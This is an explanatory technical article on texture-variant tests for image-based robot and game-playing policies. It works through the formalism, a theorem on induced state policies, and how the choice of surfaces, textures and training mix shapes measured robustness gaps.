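# Texture variants as a stress test for learned policies: what they can and cannot show about robustness

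## What a texture-variant test is

A texture-variant test measures how well a policy that has learned to act from images performs when the look of something in those images changes. Testers run the policy in two versions of an environment that behave alike but differ in the colour, pattern or surface material of some object or background. The version with the changed look is the texture variant. Testers usually conclude that the policy depended on the old look if performance drops, and that it did not if performance holds. Researchers run such tests on policies that play video games, control robot arms or plan for self-driving cars.

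### Policies and how they learn

A texture-variant test evaluates a policy, the trained rule that turns an agent's observations into actions. A game-playing policy takes the pixels on the screen and outputs a button press, and a driving planner takes pictures of the road and outputs a path. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, compared four policies for a cheap robot arm. Each takes two camera images and the positions of six joints and returns target positions for those joints, for dozens of time steps at once. A neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers computes the output from the input. The network learns to find objects during training, without a step programmed for it, and it is hard to tell from the numbers what it uses to find them.

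Two kinds of training matter here, imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, a person does the task many times by remote control while the robot records. Training then adjusts the network until, for each recorded observation, it gives high probability to the action the person took. Cowling's operator recorded 225 demonstrations of a single job, each about 17 seconds long. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy tries actions, the environment returns a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that lead to high rewards more likely. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues define the goal as the highest expected total reward in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the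 only reward comes from collecting a coin at the far end of the level.

Neither kind of training specifies which part of the image the policy should use. If every demonstration shows a red mug on a grey table, a policy that reaches for the red patch fits the recordings as well as one that reaches for the mug shape. Training may produce either policy, or one that uses some unexpected mixture of cues.

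Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction and output movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a model that expressed robot actions as text tokens. Developers start with a network already trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it further on robot data. This further training still uses imitation by default, although reinforcement learning from a robot's own attempts has recently become practical at scale. One such method more than doubled a robot's throughput on the hardest of a group of tasks that included folding laundry and making espresso. Developers hope that knowledge from the web carries over to physical control, so that a network trained on many pictures of mugs does not fail when a mug has a new pattern. A texture variant can help test whether this happens.

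An episode is one attempt at a task. In Cowling's study, each episode begins with a green ball and two red balls on a table, and succeeds if the green ball is in the basket within 30 seconds. If the ball is still in the gripper when time runs out, the episode fails. The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed. For ACT, a policy that learned from demonstrations alone, the success rate rose from 1 in 40 with 12 demonstrations to 37 in 40 with 100.

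Such figures vary even when nothing is changed on purpose. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on the same ten arrangements of the balls, the two results differed by 2 successes on average. Results also vary with the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values and the order of the examples. Two policies trained with the same data and recipe but different seeds can behave quite differently. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from a task in which a robot puts a peg into a hole. Some policies learned to drop the peg above the hole and grasp it again, which worked in simulation but depended on timing too exact for real hardware. If one policy on one texture does better than another policy on another texture, the difference may therefore come from the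 seeds.

Distribution shift, the last of the basic terms, is a difference between the conditions in training and the conditions in use. It need not be dramatic. Cowling ran the main tests at roughly half the brightness of the demonstrations, which is already a shift. A camera knocked sideways or a new tablecloth is also a shift.

### The striped mug

For example, a robot might learn from demonstrations to lift a plain red mug and succeed in 95 of 100 episodes. A tester then replaces the mug with one that has blue stripes but the same shape and weight, and puts it in the same place. The instruction is still to lift the mug, and the arm has to make exactly the same movement as before.

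A texture variant is the plainest case of a purely visual shift, which changes how the scene looks but not the physics, the goal or the starting positions. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) put visual changes to a task object that leave the required behaviour the same in one category, and cases where the instruction mentions the changed property in another. If the robot had been told to lift the red mug, the stripes would have tested language as well as vision, so the example here leaves colour out of the instruction.

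Say the robot lifts the striped mug in 60 episodes out of 100. The performance gap, which is performance in the original version minus performance in the variant, is 35 percentage points. The usual inference is that the policy is visually fragile because its movements depended on the mug being plain red. If the robot instead lifts the striped mug 94 times, the usual inference is that the policy is robust. Robustness in the full sense is continued success under a stated range of changes, where the success comes from responding to what matters for the task. For a mug, that would be its position and the direction of its handle.

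Researchers routinely draw both inferences. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) lists new textures on objects and backgrounds among the standard variations for a robot benchmark, to measure how much a policy relies on features specific to one appearance. *PF-RL* (2026) reports trials in which real robots fold clothes, stack plates, collect blocks and arrange flowers with different objects, backgrounds or lighting. It treats the results as a direct evaluation of robustness because none of these variations occurred in training. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that success averaged 95.42% across models under changed illumination, and concluded that the models' visual processing largely absorbs such changes.

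Measured gaps vary widely. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues replaced the textures and materials of the table and the surrounding scene in a set of simulated robot tasks. The success rate of OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, fell from 76.5% to 25.3%, while that of OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the same model with better fine-tuning, fell only from 97.1% to 92.4%. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues changed the scene's look or added objects while the robot was already working, and fourteen current policies lost between 1.2 and 16.2 points. A policy that loses 51 points is usually considered fragile, and one that loses 1 point is considered robust.

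That reading may well be right in many of these cases. But a success rate records only whether the policy lifted the mug, and each inference adds a cause that the rate does not measure.

The robot that fails may have had trouble seeing the striped mug. The stripes could break up the outline of the handle, or the mug could blend into a blue cloth behind it. Policies also often work from small pictures. One of the models in Cowling's study, π0.5, takes its camera images at 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves few pixels for a thin handle. A person with only that picture might miss the handle too. In that case the striped version is a harder task, and the drop reflects that difficulty, whatever the policy had learned about red. Kirk and colleagues make the general point that test cases from a different source than the training cases may be easier or harder, which makes the two scores harder to compare.

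The robot that succeeds may only be replaying a reaching movement stored from training. The mug stands where it stood in training, so a policy that does this at the start of each episode will lift a mug with stripes, or any other pattern, about as often as the red one. This is memorisation, meaning success that depends on details or action sequences specific to the training cases. It is a real possibility, since Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, saw a policy close its gripper on empty air where a missing bottle usually stood. They call this sort of stability "illusory robustness".

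### Why researchers adopted such tests

For years, the way reinforcement learning researchers tested policies made memorisation easy to miss. Researchers routinely test image classifiers on photographs outside the training set, but reinforcement learning had no such custom. Kirk and colleagues point out that work on its classic benchmarks, Atari games and simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine, scored each policy in the same environment where it had trained. If a game unfolds the same way every time, a policy that stores a sequence of button presses and ignores the screen can earn the same score as one that reacts to what is on the screen.

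*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that policies trained on one level of a Zelda-style game scored close to the maximum on that level but often did worse on other levels than a policy that pressed buttons at random. Cobbe and colleagues (2018) then measured how many training levels it takes to prevent this. They used CoinRun, which can generate any number of levels, to train agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and test them on levels the agents had never encountered. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, the agents did substantially better on the training levels than on new ones. Some of the difference remained even at 16,000.

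New levels expose memorisation, but they make its cause hard to identify, because a new level may have different gaps, monsters and scenery, and may also be harder. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) therefore kept the rules of an environment fixed and changed only what the agent observes. Their motivating example was the game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the reward grows as the character moves to the right. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the policy highlighted the timer in the corner and the clouds and textures in the background. Both track progress, since the timer runs while the character runs and the background slides backwards as the character advances. When the researchers trained an agent on the scoreboard and timer alone, it reached the same training reward as an agent with the full view. A change of scenery can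 greatly affect a policy that relies on such cues, even though the scenery has no effect on the game.

The weakness persists. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) trained a standard kind of agent in a platform game where each visual feature can be changed separately while the physics and rewards stay fixed. New backgrounds and colour or lighting effects often greatly reduced the agent's success rate. Changing the appearance of the character it controlled did much less harm.

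Robotics researchers adopted these tests because of a similar problem. LIBERO, the collection of simulated tasks that vision-language-action researchers report most often, uses the same tasks for training and testing. According to Zhou and colleagues, only the starting positions of the objects differ, by amounts too small to notice by eye. Scores are now close to the maximum, and Kadam and Parsa list recent models at 97.1%, 97.9% and 98.6%. Such similar scores give little help in choosing a robot policy, and they don't show how much of the success is recall. Researchers therefore began to alter the tasks. Recolouring or retexturing the objects was among the first changes they tried, because the original solution still works. The altered tasks do rank models differently. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the best average on the unaltered tasks but fell to 73.91% under a mixture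 of changes to camera, robot, lighting, background, image noise and layout. OpenPI, which had trailed several other models on the unaltered tasks, scored highest under these changes, at 85.31%.

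## What makes a change purely visual

The striped mug isolates the effect of appearance only if the stripes change nothing but the image. If the new paint is also slippery, the mug is harder to grip, and that could explain the fall from 95 successes to 60. Researchers state this condition exactly by writing an environment as a list of parts and allowing only one to change.

### One environment, many renderers

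In KAGE-Bench, Cherepanov and colleagues write the list as

M_ξ = (S, A, P, r, Ω, O_ξ, ρ₀, γ).

The set S contains the latent states, which are underlying facts such as positions and speeds, and the set A contains the actions. The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward for taking action a in state s is r(s, a), and ρ₀ gives the probability of each starting state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The set Ω contains the possible images, and the renderer O_ξ(o | s) gives the probability of image o when the latent state is s.

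The subscript ξ stands for all the visual settings, such as background, colours and lighting. It appears only on the name of the environment and on the renderer. A change from ξ to another setting ξ′ is therefore purely visual by definition, because every other entry in the list stays the same. Such a list is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent receives observations instead of the state.

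The performance of a policy π in M_ξ is its expected return, the average over episodes of the discounted sum of rewards:

J(π; M_ξ) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The performance gap is then J(π; M_ξ) − J(π; M_ξ′), where ξ is the original look and ξ′ is the variant. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of family, but defines a policy as generalising visually if the absolute value of this difference is below some small threshold. A policy that did much better on the variant would fail this criterion, so the signed gap is more informative.

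Most changes outside the laboratory affect more than appearance. Kirk and colleagues describe a wider family of problems, the contextual Markov decision process, in which a context stays constant within an episode but may affect the renderer, the dynamics, the reward and the starting states. In their driving example, weather and light change what the car observes, the road surface changes how it moves, the location changes where it starts, and the journey changes what counts as success. Rain can change both what the car observes and how it moves, since it blurs the camera image and wets the road.

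The KAGE game is a simulator built for visual tests, but its configuration file has settings for gravity, friction and jump force as well as for backgrounds and lights. Users could therefore change a texture and the physics in the same run. Cherepanov and colleagues prevent this by pairing training and test configurations that differ in one visual parameter and are otherwise identical.

### The part that stays and the part that changes

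A renderer that changes still has to leave something in place, or no policy could carry over from one version to the other. Song and colleagues express this by splitting the observation in two:

o = h( f(s), g_θ(s) ).

The label θ identifies the variant. The function f draws what matters for the task, such as the character, monsters and items in a platform game, and is the same in every variant. A second function, g_θ, draws the scenery and surface textures and differs between variants. A third, h, combines the two into one picture. For the mug, f would supply its position and outline, and g_θ would supply the plain red or the stripes.

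Both f and g_θ take the latent state s as input, so a policy can rely on the moving clouds in Sonic, which g_θ renders, without doing worse in training. Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting: the agent fits properties of the observation that change between variants and are irrelevant to the latent dynamics all variants share.

A small calculation, simplified from their linear model, makes the mechanism visible. Let the latent state be a single number s, and let the right action be 2s. The renderer shows two numbers. The first is always s, which plays the part of f. The second is c × s, which plays the part of g_θ, and c depends on the variant. In training, c = 1. Consider a policy that mixes the two numbers with weights α and 1 − α:

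action = 2 × [ α × (first number) + (1 − α) × (second number) ].

In training, this formula gives 2s for every α, so the training reward does not depend on α. If the variant has c = −1, the formula gives 2(2α − 1)s. A policy with α = 1 still acts correctly. With α = 0.5 it outputs zero in every state, and with α = 0 it pushes with the correct force in the wrong direction, so the three policies have very different gaps despite identical training scores.

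Training may well settle on a mixture. Song and colleagues proved that, for a one-step problem with many dimensions, gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting a network) cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on g_θ if the network starts from random values. Some gap must therefore remain in that case.

Their measure of the gap differs a little from the one used in an ordinary texture test. They assume a distribution of variants, train on a random sample from it, and subtract the average return over the whole distribution from the average return on the sample. A tester who picks one striped mug by hand learns the difference only for that mug. To estimate the average loss over a range of textures, the tester would need to state the range and draw textures from it at random.

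Song and colleagues count each renderer as a separate environment. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue instead that there is only one decision problem, with a distribution over the observations it can produce. For a purely visual shift, this relabelling does not change the average return, but it does change how one describes a failure on stripes. On their account, the policy has failed to generalise within one problem, much as an image classifier fails on a new photograph. It does not have to cope with new rules, which would be harder.

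### From images to a policy on states

An image-based policy maps images to actions, so the agent's behavior in a given latent state can depend on which image it receives. It may act one way on a clear view of a cliff and another way on a murky view of the same cliff. At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Cherepanov and colleagues presented a theorem that averages over the images to remove them from the comparison.

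The theorem covers reactive policies, which choose each action from the current image alone. Write π(a | o) for the probability that the policy takes action a on image o. The induced state policy is

π_ξ(a | s) = sum over all images o of π(a | o) × O_ξ(o | s),

with an integral in place of the sum if the images form a continuum. Each image's action probabilities count in proportion to how often the renderer produces that image from state s. Say that on a black background the renderer draws a cliff sharply with probability 0.8 and blurred with probability 0.2. If the policy jumps correctly with probability 0.99 on the sharp image and 0.79 on the blurred one, the induced probability of a correct jump is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.95.

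According to the theorem, running π on images in M_ξ produces every sequence of latent states and actions with the same probability as running π_ξ in M, the environment without a renderer. The proof follows one time step. First the renderer draws an image from the state, o ~ O_ξ(· | s). Then the policy draws an action from the image, a ~ π(· | o). Finally the dynamics draw the next state from the old state and the action, s′ ~ P(· | s, a). The dynamics do not use the image, so the image can affect the future only through the action.

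Next, we compute the probability of an action given the state. If both the state and the image are known, the action has probability π(a | o), because a reactive policy depends on the state only through the image. Averaging this over the images that the state could produce, with weights O_ξ(o | s), gives π_ξ(a | s) by definition.

With images, the process starts from ρ₀, takes actions with probabilities π_ξ(a | s) once the images have been averaged out, and moves according to P. The same is true without images for an agent that follows π_ξ, so both processes give the same distribution over whole sequences of states and actions. The return is a function of the sequence, and its average is well defined because, if no single reward exceeds R in size, the discounted sum cannot exceed R / (1 − γ). Hence J(π; M_ξ) = J(π_ξ; M).

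Writing this down for both renderers and subtracting gives the identity on which the benchmark rests:

J(π; M_ξ) − J(π; M_ξ′) = J(π_ξ; M) − J(π_ξ′; M).

The left side compares one policy under two renderers, while the right side compares two policies in one environment, with the same physics and rewards. The same holds for any score computed from the sequence of states and actions, such as distance travelled or whether the agent reached the goal, so it applies to success rates as well as returns.

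The averaging step predates its use on textures. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) combines a policy and an observation mechanism in the same way and calls the result the effective policy. Cherepanov and colleagues added the comparison between renderers.

### Three cliffs

Suppose an agent must clear three cliffs to succeed in a game, and the induced policy jumps correctly at each cliff with probability 0.95 on black and 0.30 on purple. The success rate is then 0.95³ = 0.857 on black and 0.30³ = 0.027 on purple, a gap of 83 percentage points. Two agents that received the game's latent state, with no graphics at all, would have the same success rates if they jumped correctly with these probabilities.

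The size of a gap depends on the task as well as the policy. Suppose the purple background had lowered the chance of a correct jump only from 0.95 to 0.90. Success would fall from 0.857 to 0.729 over three cliffs, and from 0.36 to 0.12 over twenty. The policy would look far more fragile over twenty cliffs, although its response to each cliff is the same. Equally sensitive policies can therefore appear to differ in robustness when they are tested on benchmarks with different episode lengths.

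A gap of zero also has more than one explanation. The purple background might make the character jump on flat ground, but the character could still clear every cliff. The success rate would stay the same, but the return would drop because the KAGE game deducts points for each jump. A blind policy, whose actions do not depend on the image, has the same induced policy under every renderer, so its gap is exactly zero however badly it plays.

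The proof also assumes that the renderer draws a fresh image at each step from the current state alone. Some visual effects work like this, such as the game's Gaussian noise, which changes with every frame. But a randomly chosen background colour normally stays for a whole episode, and this changes the success rate. If the background were black or purple with equal probability at each cliff, the average chance of a correct jump would be 0.625, and the agent would clear all three cliffs with probability 0.625³ = 0.244. If the game picks one colour per episode, the success rate is the average of 0.857 on black and 0.027 on purple, which is 0.442. Few agents reach the third cliff on purple, so 91% of those that reach it are on black, and their average chance of a correct jump there is 0.89.

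The remedy is to apply the theorem to each colour separately, then average the returns. Cherepanov and colleagues define performance over a range of visual settings the same way. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) instead handles lasting visual noise by adding a variable that evolves over time but does not affect the expected reward.

### Policies with memory

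Averaging over the current image is not enough for a policy that also uses earlier images. Suppose a robot looks into an open cupboard, the door closes, and the robot must then fetch the mug inside. In one episode it saw the mug clearly, and in another, glare hid the mug. Once the door is closed, the latent state is the same in both episodes, and the renderer can produce the same range of images from it. But the robot goes to the right cupboard only in the episode where it saw the mug, so no single set of action probabilities for that state, computed from current images, describes both episodes.

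The renderer still causes any gap between the two versions, even when the policy has memory, because they differ in nothing else. But a policy with memory can't be reduced to a policy on latent states alone.

The reduction also works for a policy with finite memory because, as Müller and Montúfar note, one can treat such a policy as memoryless by adding its memory to the state of the system. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) describes the construction, in which the environment and the policy together move through pairs of a latent state and a memory setting. An image now influences both the physical action and what the policy stores, so averaging over images gives the joint probability of the two for each pair. The result is harder to interpret than "jumps correctly at a cliff with probability 0.30", because a neural network's memory may hold thousands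 of numbers with no obvious meaning.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that, under mild conditions, every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart on states with the same expected return. The counterpart's probability of taking action a in state s is the (discounted) number of times the original policy took a in s, divided by the (discounted) number of times it was in s. A visual gap therefore always equals the difference in return between some pair of state policies. But finding that pair requires observing the behaviour first, so the policies cannot be worked out state by state from the images.

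The counterpart may also behave differently from one episode to the next. An example from Laroche and colleagues has one state and two actions, continue and stop. If the original policy continues nine times and then stops, every episode lasts ten steps. Without discounting, the memoryless counterpart stops with probability 0.1 at each step. Its episodes also last ten steps on average, but about 35% of them run longer. On a robot with a strict time limit, the two policies would have different success rates even though their expected returns are equal.

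The simple theorem is a fair approximation for many current robot policies. Kadam and Parsa describe most vision-language-action models as "effectively Markovian", meaning they act only on the current time step. Long histories take a lot of computation to process, and policies trained on them can pick up cues that do not cause the correct action. The agent that Cherepanov and colleagues trained also received one frame at a time. Applying the theorem to policies that output dozens of movements at once, like those in Cowling's study, requires a small adjustment. Later movements in a batch depend on an image that is already out of date, so one has to treat the whole batch as a single action.

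That may not stay true for long. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) describes a model that receives its past video directly, for tasks that depend on information from minutes earlier. It takes 0.68 seconds per decision, close to the time a single-frame model takes. A texture that appears early in an episode can affect such a policy's actions long after the texture has left the view.

### What the identity leaves open

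Even for a reactive policy, the identity shows only that the cause of a gap lies in the renderer. The fall from 0.95 to 0.30 at the cliffs has several possible explanations. The policy may have treated black pixels as empty space, or relied on the contrast between the character and the background, or on the image's overall brightness. All of these change when black becomes purple and could produce the same induced probabilities. Changing one parameter at a time narrows the cause to the background, which still has many features.

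The identity also does not show whether a better policy could have done well on purple. Zelezetsky and colleagues assume that the optimal policy is the same under every renderer. This is true for a policy with access to the latent state, since states, dynamics and rewards do not change. A policy that receives only images may have less information. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each image identifies the state behind it, an assumption that the theorem on induced policies does not need. If the purple background matched the ground so closely that a ledge and a drop produced the same image, every reactive policy would have to jump with the same probability at both, and 0.30 might be close to the best possible.

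## Choosing the objects, textures and training mix

A purely visual change rules out physics as the cause of a performance gap, but the size of the gap still depends on which surfaces change, which textures replace the old ones, and how varied the training was. These choices can make a policy look robust or fragile.

### Which surfaces to change

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, tested a real robot that picks up objects, such as a Pepsi can, from the top of a cabinet. They covered either the cabinet top or the wall behind it, using the same kinds of patterned paper for both. The success rate was 91.7% with nothing changed, 88.9% with new paper on the wall and 52.8% with new paper on the cabinet top. A tester who changed only one surface could have judged the policy robust or fragile, depending on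 which surface they chose.

The cabinet top surrounds the can in the image, so a new pattern there may make the can harder to pick out. Training probably matters too, since the policy learned from more than 115,000 demonstrations with quite varied backgrounds but only three tables. Other changes to the scene fell in between or did more harm. Success was 83.3% under new lighting, 80.6% with new distractor objects (things on the cabinet that the robot should ignore) and 45.8% with the camera at a new angle.

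The same study introduced Factor World, a set of 19 simulated tasks with 11 factors that a tester can vary: the lighting, the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the distractors, the background texture, the table's texture and position, and the texture, size, shape and starting position of the objects. Xie and colleagues measured gaps for seven of these factors on three tasks (placing a block, moving a block between bins and opening a door). They drew 100 new values for each factor and averaged the results over five training seeds per task.

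New object textures produced about as large a gap as new camera positions, and new table textures about as large a gap as new table positions. Distractors and lighting produced smaller gaps. New backgrounds were harder than either in simulation but had been the easiest change on the real robot. Xie and colleagues suggest that the variety of backgrounds in the real robot's training data explains the difference. If so, a ranking of surfaces by difficulty partly reflects the training data.

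Benchmarks differ in which surfaces they change. In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues retexture the scene but not the objects. *RoboBenchMart* (2025), a simulated shop, varies the surfaces of walls, floors, ceilings and doors. Doing well on either benchmark does not show that a policy can lift an object with an unfamiliar texture, such as a striped mug.

### One setting can change several visual properties

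When Cherepanov and colleagues switched the background of the KAGE game from black to purple, the success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.07. (Each figure is an average over ten training runs of the best score in the run.)

Switching the background from black to purple with a single setting can change its hue, its brightness and its contrast with whatever stands in front. In the standard web colours, black has red, green and blue values of (0, 0, 0), and purple has (128, 0, 128). Suppose the character is teal, which is (0, 128, 128). On black, the character stands out in the green and blue channels. On purple, the blue value is 128 everywhere, so the character disappears from the blue channel, and in the red channel it now appears dark against a bright background. A common formula for brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. With this formula, the background's brightness rises from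 0 to 53, and the difference in brightness between it and the character shrinks from 90 to 37.

Cherepanov and colleagues also tested filters that each change one property of the picture. Success fell from 0.90 to 0.04 with a brightness filter, from 0.94 to 0.08 with a contrast filter, from 1.00 to 0.02 with a saturation filter and from 0.86 to 0.01 with a shift in hue. But the filters alter the whole picture, including the character and the ground, so the results don't show which property of the purple background caused the failure. A better comparison would add a grey background exactly as bright as the purple one. If the agent also failed on grey, hue would not be needed to explain the failure on purple.

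### How many textures, and how to pick them

A test on a few textures gives an uncertain estimate of a policy's average success rate across textures, however many episodes the tester runs. Suppose the success rate varies between textures with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average over three randomly chosen textures then has a standard error of 20/√3, or about 12 points, even if the tester knows the success rate on each of the three exactly. With 81 textures, the standard error is about 2 points.

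Simulators make it practical to use many textures. Factor World has over 100 settings for each factor, while KitchenShift, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, had fewer than ten. Fei and colleagues draw scene textures from a collection of 950. Other recent tests use far fewer textures. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) tests on five new table appearances, and also mixes one of 16 textures into the image at two strengths.

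The calculation above assumes that the tester draws textures at random, but benchmark builders often do not. Cherepanov and colleagues first ran a pilot sweep with a standard agent, then picked 34 pairs of settings to include both mild and severe gaps. Across their ten background pairs, average success fell from 0.90 to 0.42. The agent lost 99% of its success on some pairs and nothing on others, so a different selection could have produced almost any average.

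Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 altered tasks, 2,000 for each of seven kinds of change. They ran several widely used models on these tasks and removed the ones that all or most of the models solved. They also balanced the remaining tasks across the subtypes of change. Of the 2,000 background tasks, 1,076 remained, the fewest for any kind of change. Removing the easy tasks helps distinguish good models from each other, but the score no longer estimates how often a new texture causes failure. For example, a policy that solves 92% of the remaining background tasks and all of the removed ones would score about 96% on the full 2,000.

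### Keeping textures out of training

A held-out texture is one used only for testing. Xie and colleagues split their 162 texture images into 81 for training and 81 for testing. They also use plain colours from a continuous range but report no such split for them, so a test colour may be nearly identical to a training colour.

Colours with different names may not be independent either. In *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*, Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robot arms to pick up a cube among red, green and blue distractors. Policies trained with imitation learning also learned to ignore white distractors, which were absent from training. Hsu and colleagues think the training colours probably helped, because images encode white as the sum of red, green and blue. A tester should therefore compare training and test textures by pixel values as well as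 by name.

Benchmarks also differ in how much variety they allow in training. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official protocol for LIBERO-Plus trains a policy only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, so every altered scene is new to it. Fei and colleagues also built a second training set of over 20,000 recordings with altered scenes. They replayed the original demonstrations in those scenes, using textures that don't appear in the test, and kept the successful runs. For a policy trained on this set, the same test measures how well it handles new textures after training on many others.

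*EBench* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of variety into the standard training data. It randomises backgrounds, objects and instructions, and takes the training and test textures from separate pools. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* does something similar on a smaller scale, with 16 table appearances for training. In *RoboBenchMart*, by contrast, the test wall and floor textures also occur in training. Its "unseen scenes" condition combines them with new shop layouts, so a drop in performance there does not show that a new texture caused difficulty.

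A split can have more than two levels. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) divides 138 household objects into 48 that appear in training, 43 new objects of a familiar class (a new bowl, for instance) and 47 from new classes. These objects differ in shape, so this is not a texture test, but a texture test could similarly separate a new wood grain from a material the policy has never encountered. The benchmark also keeps 37 of the objects from new classes private to prevent developers from training on them. Gao and colleagues publish the EBench test set, so its textures stay held out only as long as developers don't train on them.

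For vision-language-action models, "held out" usually means absent from the robot training data, since the web images used in pretraining may well include brick walls and striped mugs.

### How often each appearance occurs in training

Some textures fall between familiar and held-out because the policy met them only rarely in training. In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) varied this exposure in steps using Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools, eats and fights. Their version, CrafterOODapp, gives the kinds of object that the agent deals with most often up to four colour-based appearances each.

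The first appearance makes up 25% to 100% of these objects in training, and the other three make up the rest in equal shares. The test contains only the other three, in equal shares. As a control, Stanić and colleagues also trained and tested agents on the first appearance alone.

The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. If the agent unlocks achievement i in s_i percent of episodes, its score is

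S = exp( (1/22) × [ ln(1 + s₁) + … + ln(1 + s₂₂) ] ).

The logarithms give extra weight to rare achievements. Raising the success rate on one achievement from 0% to 1% increases the score by about 3%, while raising it from 90% to 100% increases the score by about 0.5%. A three-point drop in score therefore doesn't mean that success fell by three percentage points. For scale, the simplest of the agents scored 10.3 in ordinary Crafter and 6.9 in a version that hid the inventory.

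The experiment compared six agents, each trained for a million steps with ten seeds. PPO-CNN is a standard reinforcement learning agent with a small image network, and PPO-SPCNN has a much larger network that keeps the image at full resolution. The two LSTM agents add memory. OC-SA and OC-CA are "object-centric", which means their networks divide the image into patches and learn which patches to attend to. Each cell below gives the average score on the training mix, then the average score on the test.

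| First appearance | Each of the others | PPO-CNN | PPO-SPCNN | LSTM-CNN | LSTM-SPCNN | OC-SA | OC-CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 9.2 / 9.2 | 10.7 / 11.0 | 10.7 / 11.0 | 11.5 / 11.6 | 9.7 / 9.7 | 9.9 / 9.2 |
| 52% | 16% | 9.9 / 10.0 | 11.1 / 11.2 | 11.5 / 11.4 | 11.1 / 11.0 | 9.6 / 10.6 | 9.4 / 9.9 |
| 76% | 8% | 9.9 / 9.2 | 11.5 / 10.5 | 10.7 / 10.4 | 11.6 / 10.7 | 9.8 / 9.2 | 11.3 / 10.5 |
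| 88% | 4% | 10.1 / 9.1 | 12.2 / 10.2 | 11.5 / 10.1 | 11.3 / 9.8 | 10.5 / 9.4 | 11.2 / 9.4 |
| 94% | 2% | 10.9 / 8.6 | 12.0 / 9.2 | 11.4 / 9.1 | 11.7 / 9.8 | 10.5 / 9.9 | 10.8 / 8.8 |
| 97% | 1% | 10.5 / 7.3 | 11.8 / 7.7 | 11.9 / 8.2 | 12.0 / 8.6 | 10.3 / 9.3 | 10.8 / 8.8 |
| 100% | 0% | 10.5 / 7.3 | 11.8 / 7.7 | 10.7 / 5.8 | 11.9 / 6.8 | 11.1 / 8.0 | 10.7 / 7.6 |

PPO-CNN scored 9.2 in both training and testing when all four appearances were equally common. With no exposure to the test appearances, it scored 10.5 in training and 7.3 in testing. In the control, where the appearance never changed, it scored 10.4 in training and 10.3 in testing. Its results for 1% and 0% exposure are identical, including the standard deviations, which may be a copying error, so the table is little help in judging whether 1% exposure is better than none for this agent.

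Six of the seven rows test rare or common appearances rather than unseen ones. Even at 1%, the agent has some chance to learn from experience, but the amount of practice it gets depends on how common the object is. An ordinary Crafter world has about 189 trees, so if the game picks each object's appearance separately, a world contains about two trees of each rare kind. It has only about 15 zombies, so a zombie of a given rare kind would turn up about once in seven worlds.

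This distinction affects the case for object-centric agents, which Stanić and colleagues conclude generalise better in the hardest conditions. At 1% exposure, the evidence for OC-SA is good, since it scored 9.3 against 7.3 and 7.7 for the two PPO agents without memory. At zero exposure, it scored 8.0 against 7.3 and 7.7. Scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of around 1, so a ten-seed average is uncertain by about 0.3, and OC-SA's lead over PPO-SPCNN could easily be chance. OC-CA, at 7.6, was slightly behind PPO-SPCNN. OC-SA also lost about as much as PPO-CNN between training and testing, 3.1 points against 3.2. The experiment supports the view that OC-SA learns more from rare examples, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent copes with appearances it has never seen.

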